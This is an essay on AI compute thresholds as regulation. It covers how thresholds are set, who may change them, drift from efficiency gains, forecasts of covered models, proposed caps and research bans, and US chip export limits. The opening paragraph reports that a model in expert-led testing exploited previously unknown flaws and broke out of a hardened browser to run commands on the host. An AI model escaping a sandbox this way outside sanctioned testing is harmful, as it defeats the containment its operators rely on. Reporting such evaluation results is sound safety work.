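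By 1 September the company had decided that it did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered and used two unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

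Precautionary classification of this kind does widen coverage, because the rule then also applies to models that nobody can show to be below the threshold. Under the imaginary 24-hour law, METR's best estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would exempt it, but the confidence interval runs to 40 hours, so a regulator who had to rule out 24 hours could not. A more precise test with the same best estimate might have cleared the model. Imprecise tests therefore extend a precautionary rule even if nobody lowers the threshold, and models that are hard to test will be covered more often than their abilities justify.

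With Astra, the doubt lasted 25 days and ended in confirmation, so the precaution only brought forward controls that OpenAI would have applied anyway. An objector would have better evidence if models stayed in the "cannot rule out" category for years and testers rarely cleared one. The Critical level worked as a trigger, and the pause did not turn into a ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced Astra's release, with advanced cybersecurity work initially limited to a group of testers. But a company that wants to sell its model has a strong motive to resolve such doubts quickly, and an agency that would be blamed for an accident has a much weaker one.

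The AI Act places a similar burden on developers above its compute threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". Under Article 52, the Commission rejects that argument if the provider can't demonstrate it (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A provider may later ask the Commission to reassess a model it has designated (text published by Hannes Snellman). These procedures limit the effect of a mistaken classification only if the Commission sometimes agrees with the provider.

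### Gaps in what the law counts

Developers can also improve a model in ways that a compute definition does not cover. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four: fine-tuning an existing model, using an existing model to help train a new one, enlarging a model instead of starting from scratch, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Most of these are ordinary ways to save money, so a model can fall outside the definition even if its developer never meant to avoid the law.

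Pistillo and Villalobos propose a correction for each gap, and each correction would make the rule cover more. Under their proposal, the American reporting rule, since revoked, would have counted fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. For models built with the help of another model, they suggest allowing for a reduction in training compute of up to about a factor of ten. If the EU applied that factor in full, a developer who reused a model in this way would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after only 10^24 of its own, even though the number in the Act had not changed.

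Officials can make some corrections without amending the law. The European Commission's guidelines cover "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, and "quantized" models, which store their numbers less precisely to save space. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers who make such versions of a model above 10^23 FLOP must count the compute that went into the original. The Commission was defining which models count as general-purpose, and the threshold for that is much lower than the one for systemic risk.

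The definition of training compute looks exact, but it also leaves some questions with no obvious answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count computation twice when a training run fails and has to restart from an earlier point. If a model goes on learning after its release, counting everything it does as training would eventually bring many more models over the threshold. They also imagine a developer who uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. If the law covers the new model because a covered model helped to design it, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also cover the next one, which the new model helped to design.

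Some of these corrections are not steps down a slippery slope. If a legislature meant to cover a company's most capable model and the company releases a compressed copy, counting the compute used to train the original preserves what the legislature decided. The same company has the same duties, and it already knows the compute figure. The tenfold allowance for reused models is more doubtful. The reason for the rule may apply equally to those models, but the change could bring in developers who never came near 10^25 and had planned on being exempt. A legislature should debate that change as openly as it would debate lowering the threshold.

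Counting the computation a model uses to answer could be a larger change still, depending on how officials do it. They might ask a developer how much computation it allows for a single answer and test the model at that setting. This would involve the same companies and reveal nothing about their customers. Recording what each customer does would be a new step because, as Ansari notes, monitoring every query affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring every training run. If people run a model on their own computers, officials could record its use only by monitoring those computers, which Togelius predicted an effective rule would require.

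Objectors can accept that each correction is faithful to the law's purpose and still worry about the combined effect, because a purpose such as "cover the most dangerous models" can justify increasingly intrusive ways of finding them. A legislature can avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of information it will never demand, and accepting that the rule will not cover some dangerous models as a result.

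### Who may change the number

The texts of the AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 give very different people the power to revise a compute threshold.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the figure | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | A state agency, with the approval of a nine-member board | The legislature |
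| When | Whenever necessary to reflect the state of the art | By January 2027, then every year | At any time, with official advice by January 2027 and every year after |
| Limit on lowering it | No minimum figure | Training must also cost more than $100 million | A new law |
| Can officials cover a model below the figure? | Yes, by designating it | No | No |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technology makes this necessary. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. According to Heim and Koessler, these are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions, so the requirement doesn't settle whether the figure should go up or down.

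The Commission has to consult experts from the member states before it makes a change. Under *Article 97* of the EU's AI Act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although changes already in force would stand. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. The politicians have real control, but only if they pay attention, since a change takes effect if neither body objects. Volokh's point about small changes that busy people don't notice applies here with some force.

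The Commission's power is also limited in a way that matters for the danger case. Article 97 lists the provisions that the Commission can amend or supplement by this procedure, and the duties in Article 55 are not among them. The Commission could extend those duties to more models, but turning a duty to test a model into a duty to obtain a licence would take new legislation.

California's SB 1047 changed several times in the legislature. The final version dropped the Frontier Model Division, the office that had alarmed Andreessen Horowitz. According to the bill's summary, the state's Government Operations Agency would instead have had to update the definition of a covered model each year. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations. The board's nine members would have included at least one person from industry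 and one from the open-source community.

The $100 million cost floor would have restrained the agency more than the board did, because the bill covered a new model only if it passed both the floor and the compute figure. The effective threshold was therefore the larger of the compute figure and the amount of compute that $100 million would buy. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was very confident that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by 2027. If it cost $50 million, a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied. Lowering the compute figure would then make no difference, but raising it above 2 × 10^26 would still raise the threshold. In practice, the agency could have loosened the rule but would have had almost no power to tighten it, which is the reverse of what Andreessen Horowitz feared from the earlier office.

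The legislators who drafted SB 53 kept the power to revise its definitions. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly (2025) records that an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust one of the definitions by regulation, and that the bill's sponsors removed this power in response to opponents. They also raised the revenue figure for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the department's yearly review as a response to "scope creep" as more models pass the threshold, while National Law Review predicts that the review will cause the law's scope to evolve. Both could be right. The department has to aim for definitions that fit models "at the frontier" and "well-resourced" developers, so it would have trouble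 justifying a recommendation to cover small companies. But its yearly report gives anyone who wants a wider law a regular occasion to ask for one.

### Floors, expiry dates and supermajorities

A legislature can change a floor it has written into statute, but only by voting in public. A floor based on cost also helps small developers, who understand their budgets better than they understand FLOP and can see at once that the law doesn't apply to them.

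An expiry date changes what happens when nobody acts. If a threshold lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, its supporters have to make their case again and show how the reports were useful. The AI Act's five-year limit on the Commission's power is much weaker, because the power continues if nobody objects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter, since emergency changes to its thresholds lapse by default. But a renewal vote also gives the legislature a chance to add new duties, and soon after a serious accident it might well replace a modest rule with a harsh one. An expiry date is therefore most useful to objectors who think public alarm about AI will fade.

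A supermajority requirement would let legislators lower a threshold only with, for example, two-thirds of the votes. In an ordinary statute this is mostly symbolic, because a later legislature can repeal the requirement by a simple majority. Like the clause against owner liability that Volokh suggested for traffic cameras, it might still embarrass legislators who wanted to remove it. A constitutional amendment would bind them, but probably few people would want to put a compute threshold in a constitution. The requirement should apply only to lowering the threshold, because if raising it also took two-thirds, a minority could keep an outdated rule in force.

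### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these disputes by regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Regulators would not have to decide how to count a failed training run, or whether a modified model is a new one. A covered company might regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found and how it had looked for them.

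They expect such a threshold to need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Ball had made a related point a year earlier in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Companies generally want to grow, so few will stay small just to avoid a rule about size. They already want to cut compute costs, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to use less compute.

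A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenues as part of a developer's own. The law combines the two approaches by setting separate thresholds for compute and revenue.

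A $1 billion spending threshold is reassuring for someone who fears controls on small developers and home computers, because nobody spends that much by accident and lowering the figure far enough to affect hobbyists would require an enormous and very visible change. But the proposal still has ambiguities. Its sample definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human thinking across a wide range of tasks, and a company with many research projects could argue at length about which ones qualify.

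The proposal also does little to limit the covered companies' duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what those duties should be, and describe possibilities ranging from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. Regulating a whole company also gives officials a reason to look at its staff vetting, its trade secrets and the models it uses only internally. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly want outside auditors to assess a company's practices as a whole. They describe four levels of scrutiny, and recommend the lowest as a starting point for frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An objector could argue that the duties might increase from one level to the next while the list of companies stays the same.

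Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a more serious weakness. Dangerous abilities may spread until models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and a law about large companies would then miss much of the danger. They say such a world might conceivably call for strict rules on using and possessing powerful models, but that these rules would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work. They admit they have no very good answer. So the proposal keeps regulation away from ordinary people only as long as the danger stays with the biggest companies. If the danger spreads, it will create pressure to regulate everyone else, probably even if no threshold had ever existed.

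### A power to loosen and a power to tighten

Any power that lets officials raise an outdated threshold will usually let them lower it too. Withholding that power prevents quiet extensions but leaves developers subject to a rule that officials know is too broad. One compromise is to let an agency raise the threshold or grant exemptions on its own, but require legislation to lower the threshold, add duties or demand new kinds of information. SB 1047's cost floor would have had roughly this effect on the compute threshold.

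The compromise causes delay when the danger is greater than expected. OpenAI took 25 days to reach a decision after doubts arose about Astra, and it had tightened its controls at the start. The Parliament and the Council can take up to six months just to consider a change to the European threshold, and a California bill may have to wait for the next legislative session. An emergency power that expires within weeks would shorten the delay, but it would also let officials briefly tighten the rule without a vote.

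A legislature loses little by making its threshold hard to lower while the most dangerous models are also among the largest, because the threshold already covers them. The delay in lowering it matters more as smaller models gain the same abilities, because a rule that is hard to extend protects small developers but also leaves the public exposed to dangerous models below the threshold.

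## How technical progress changes what a fixed threshold covers

A threshold's effect can change even when the law stays the same, because circumstances change. Political scientists call this policy drift. For example, inflation makes a minimum wage fixed in dollars worth less every year.

Developers use more compute for their largest models each year, so more models cross a fixed compute threshold. This growth matters most when the threshold is a trigger. Developers also find ways to get the same ability from less compute, which matters most for caps because models just below the line become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about five times a year and that efficiency improves roughly two to six times a year.

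Drift alone is not a slippery slope, because it requires no further decision, but it changes who has to act. If a trigger covers more companies every year, people who want wide coverage can get it by blocking amendments, while people who voted for a narrow rule have to win another vote to keep it narrow. A guarantee that the legislature will never change the number would therefore let coverage keep growing.

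### How many models a fixed trigger will cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It uses a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The database lists models that are notable for their citations, cost, number of users, performance or historical importance. Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, and left out 2024 because new models take some months to enter the database.

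1. They projected the total compute that the world will use for AI. Their central growth rate is 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the faster historical rate (6.3).
2. They assumed that 40 per cent of this compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of it.

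They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying uncertain quantities such as the share of compute that goes to the largest model. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
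| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

In the table's forecast, the number of models above the European threshold grows sevenfold in four years, and each year adds more than the last. But a legislature could keep the total at about 25 by multiplying the threshold by ten every two years. The forecast has 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028.

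The number of models the law regulates could be lower or higher than these figures. It could be lower because some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and video generators may not count as general-purpose AI. It could be higher because the AI Act may also cover companies that modify someone else's model, and the database misses many models that are well behind the leaders. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, but only 156 were notable enough for the database. By 2028 a model of 10^25 FLOP will also be well behind the leaders, so 165 is more likely to be too low than too high as a count of all such models.

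Kumar and Manning tested their method by reproducing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell inside their 90 per cent interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they built the method using the same years.

Later counts are a better test, but so far they cover only the first year. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, contains 33 models, plus 22 more that might be above the threshold. That fits a forecast of 45 by the end of 2025 but doesn't test the forecast of 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its low and high scenarios were 10 and 80. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement only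 modestly supports either.

It has also become hard for outsiders to count these models. Eight of the 33 on Epoch AI's list have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them because of how well they perform and how many chips their developers own. When it estimated compute from test scores for models whose true figure it knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator who receives reports from developers would not have this problem, so a reporting duty would help a legislature see how much the set of models its threshold covers had changed.

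Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models above a fixed threshold could strain regulators and burden too many developers. They suggest more staff for the regulator, lighter duties for less risky models, or a narrower scope. The last two would loosen the rule. An overworked regulator might ask for a higher threshold, or it might ask for a bigger budget to hire enough staff to regulate more companies.

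### A threshold tied to the largest model

A legislature could avoid repeated amendments by setting the threshold relative to the largest model so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months, and for the next three months the rule covers any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They expect such a rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35. Their medians for the fixed European threshold imply about 48 new models in 2028.

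A threshold set relative to the largest models rises automatically as those models grow, which is the opposite of the change objectors fear. It also fits the wording of the AI Act better than a fixed number, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret the most advanced models as a group that changes over time, and conclude that the Commission should adjust the compute figure as the group changes.

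The drawback is that a model can leave the group without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27, and a rival preparing a model of 5 × 10^26 no longer has to test it. Kumar and Manning recognise that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the leaders. Abilities that nobody has seen before are most likely to appear in the leading models, which favours a relative threshold. An absolute threshold makes more sense if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't depend on how many better models exist.

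### The falling cap

A cap forbids the largest training runs, so growth in compute cannot bring more and more models under its duties. More efficient training is the greater difficulty. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, to stop anyone from building a model more capable than such a run can produce today. If better training methods then cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, after t years a run of only 10^24 / g^t FLOP will produce an equally capable model. To keep preventing more capable models, governments would have to lower the cap to that figure.

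One person training a model on a home graphics card would need about 200 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. This estimate assumes that the card performs 312 trillion operations per second, the speed of the A100 data-centre chip in Heim and Koessler's example, which the best gaming cards roughly match on paper. It also assumes that training uses half of the card's capacity, the utilisation Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. At that rate, the card would complete about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

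| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap needed after five years | Time for one card to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 10 months |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 9.5 days |
| 10 times | 10^19 FLOP | 18 hours |

At a threefold yearly gain, one patient person with a gaming computer could break the cap within five years of its adoption, and at a sixfold gain the work would take such a computer less than two weeks. The calculation leaves out improvements in graphics cards, which would shorten these times, and the smaller memory of home cards, which would lengthen them.

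Supporters of caps accept this reasoning. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *The Closing Window* that if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold, the threshold "must be lowered". He adds that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one. Scher and colleagues write that without limits on research, any "non-draconian" system of checks would survive only a few years. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a worldwide power to halt large training runs, say in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. Under that procedure, ordinary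 research would routinely lower the cap.

For caps, the table supports Togelius's prediction that governments would have to monitor home computers, because a cap of 10^20 FLOP has little effect unless someone can find out what those computers are doing.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The answer depends heavily on the yearly gain, which nobody knows well. Researchers commonly estimate this gain by choosing a level of ability and comparing how much compute successive models needed to reach it. With few models to compare, this can give absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

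The alternative is a statistical model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on one scale of ability. They assumed that

ability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the training compute, k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6. But the result changes a great deal with k. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues put the whole range at 1 to 50.

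Other estimates fall on both sides of 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports one based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, about a 2.7-fold reduction each year. It also cites a figure of 3.22, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 or 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are combined. It forecasts about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's own best guess is 10, with an interval of 2 to 50.

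At 60 times a year, the cap after five years would be so low that one graphics card could reach it in eight seconds, which is a good reason not to project the highest estimates that far ahead. These estimates are also less relevant to a cap than they look, because they measure how little compute developers need to match an ability that another model already has. One way to match it is to distil a small model from a larger one. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the original BERT with about 3 per cent of its training compute. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation needs a more capable model to learn from. It would help people copy the best models that existed when a cap began, but not surpass them.

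The gains may also be smaller in small training runs. According to Epoch AI, one set of experiments found that the transformer, the design behind most language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements help large runs more than small ones, the needed cap would fall more slowly as it approached the amount of compute a home computer can supply, and the times in the table would be too short.

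### Why supporters of caps want to restrict research

To keep the cap at 10^24, governments would have to stop people from finding more efficient methods, as Scher and colleagues try to do with the research bans in their treaty. If such bans reduced the yearly efficiency gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the cap would have to fall only to 1.3 × 10^23 in five years, and one graphics card would need about 27 years to reach it. Governments could then leave home computers alone, but they would be controlling what scientists may study. Barnett suggests that officials could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work.

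Scher and colleagues worry about sudden discoveries as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would require lowering a cap of 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 at once, perhaps with little warning.

Barnett thinks some research restrictions would probably be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Whether they would be depends on which estimate of technical progress is right. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, three months of progress reduces it by about a quarter, and governments could allow for that by setting the cap a little lower at the start. But if it falls by a factor of 60 each year, three months of progress reduces it by almost two-thirds. Barnett also warns that restrictions on human researchers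 would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

A compute cap might slow efficiency gains even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes that matter more at larger scales. On this view, efficiency seemed to improve quickly because developers were using much more compute each year, and a cap would stop that growth. If this is correct, the cap would need to fall less than the table suggests, and the case for restricting research is weaker.

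However, the evidence for this view is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10^23. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better data. A compute cap would not stop developers from improving their data, so the cap would probably have to fall, but nobody can say with confidence how fast.

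A slippery slope argument adds little against the treaty, which includes research bans from the start. It has more force against a plain cap if the government adopting it has not considered what it would do when the cap began to fail in the third or fourth year. The government would then have to lower the cap, restrict research or let more capable models through. Its officials would find the last option hard to choose, because they would already have accepted that such models are too dangerous to allow.

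### The purpose of the threshold

Whether technical progress is a reason to raise or lower a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose, and only partly on whether it is a trigger or a cap. As compute grows, a trigger meant for the few leading models comes to cover too many, which is a reason to raise it. There is reason to lower a cap meant to keep AI below a fixed level of ability, because progress makes the models it allows too capable.

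A trigger, like a cap, can come under pressure to be lowered if its supporters justify it by an absolute level of danger. Suppose a legislature wants a report on every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP because only models trained with at least that much compute can do so. If efficiency improves 3 times a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years to keep covering models with that ability. At least 50 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Companies would still only have to report, but the duty would apply to many that had expected to be exempt.

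Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall. If hospitals, software companies and police become better at dealing with what AI can do, a model of the same ability becomes less dangerous, and the threshold could stay where it is or even rise. This argument fits cyberattacks well, since companies can repair the flaws that attackers use. It would not persuade people who want a cap because they fear superintelligence, such as Scher and colleagues, who doubt that any defence would be good enough.

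For caps, this comes close to a logical slippery slope. Someone who believes nobody should be allowed to train a model above a certain ability, and who learns that such a model now takes a tenth of the compute, has no principled reason to keep the old compute limit. But this conclusion depends on both that belief and the factual claim about efficiency. Someone who only supports requiring reports on the largest training runs has accepted neither, and can consistently oppose a lower threshold. Whether a government would keep lowering its cap until it covered home computers is an empirical question, because it might decide that the burden was too great and abandon the cap.

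Laws often have more than one purpose. SB 53's yearly review focuses on frontier models, which is a reason to raise the threshold over time, but the bill also warns about smaller models, which is a reason to lower it. Someone who wants to know whether such a law's threshold is likely to rise or fall could ask its sponsors what should happen to it if training became ten times as efficient.

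## What has happened to thresholds already in law

Objectors expect governments to tighten thresholds after adopting them. There is little history to test this against, because the first compute threshold for AI dates from October 2023. By December 2026 that history included a repeal, a veto, several new laws and a licensing rule that nobody enforced. American limits on AI chip exports are a year older, and officials have revised them every year.

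### Four ways to measure a change

A threshold can become stricter in one respect and looser in another, so anyone who says it has "tightened" needs to say how. The number can change, the duties it triggers can grow or shrink, and it can cover more or fewer developers. The rule can also end, or remain law while officials ignore it.

These measures often give different results. The AI Act's compute threshold has not changed, but more models exceed it each year, which is an example of policy drift. That growth supports the slippery slope argument only if having the rule makes legislators less willing to correct it.

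### The federal line at 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In January 2025, in his last days in office, his administration used the same threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls. The rule covered the weights of closed models, which are the learned numbers that a developer keeps private. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a company that had trained a closed model with 10^26 operations or more would need authorisation to send its weights to a broad set of countries. The threshold had moved from a reporting rule to a licensing rule in less than fifteen months. Opponents of thresholds predict this kind of step, although the licence was for sending a model abroad, not for training it.

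Neither rule lasted. President Trump revoked the order that same month. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS left the text in its regulations until November 2026, when a new rule removed it along with the control on model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's statement in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced". In the summer of 2026, the regulations still contained a licence threshold at 10^26 that had no practical effect.

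The reporting rule may not have affected many companies either. Kumar and Manning estimate that developers had released no model above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, three weeks before the order ended. The episode is evidence that officials will reuse a number for a stricter purpose. But companies and officials had hardly begun to get used to the threshold, so the episode is poor evidence about what happens when they do.

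### The states and the European Union

California's legislature passed a strict bill and then a milder one. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but requires published frameworks and incident reports instead. States then began adding duties again. In 2026 California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, both on outside bodies that check AI systems. Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act also covers the largest developers.

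An objector can fairly describe this as a move from publishing to auditing within a few years. But the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted audits before any state had a threshold, so SB 53 can't have given legislators the idea. SB 53 may have made audits easier to pass, since an auditor can check a company against the framework it has published. An objector would need evidence of this from the Illinois debates, such as statements by legislators that they supported audits because California's law had gone smoothly.

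The compute thresholds have changed less than the legal duties. California's first official advice on its definitions isn't due until January 2027, so its threshold of 10^26 has not yet faced a review. The European Commission has had the power to change its threshold since 2024, but Ansari lists 10^25 as still in force in September 2026. The Commission's guidelines changed what some developers must count toward a lower threshold, which defines general-purpose models. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications.

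State thresholds have also survived attempts to remove them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A slippery slope argument based only on the people pushing for stricter rules leaves out this opposition.

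### Bills before Congress

The federal government had no AI compute threshold in force in December 2026, but members of Congress were drafting one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its safety rules would cover companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have to publish a safety plan, as in California, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and that the audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

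The sponsors later moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. It covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill would go well beyond reporting and let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict work on a model, including its use inside the company, if that work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

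The bill would therefore use the threshold from Biden's order to trigger a much stronger power than the order did. Someone who had worried only about legislators lowering the threshold would have missed this change. But the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and Trahan was still rewriting it at the start of December.

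Trahan's changes matter for the slippery slope argument because they show that the same federal threshold could block stricter state laws or allow them, depending on one clause. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An objector might have welcomed that, since it would have replaced many possible slopes in the states with a single federal one. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan announced that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors.

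Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The bill is closer than any law in force to the outcome that critics of thresholds fear, but its sponsors proposed it directly, without first asking for a reporting rule.

### Chip export limits from 2022 to 2024

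The US Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It measured a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The bureau set the limit just below that, at 4,800, but restricted a chip only if its links to other chips were also fast.

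Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers. These chips kept most of the computing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower links, which made them legal to sell there. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering link speed. It kept the performance limit and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's performance relative to its size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same power.

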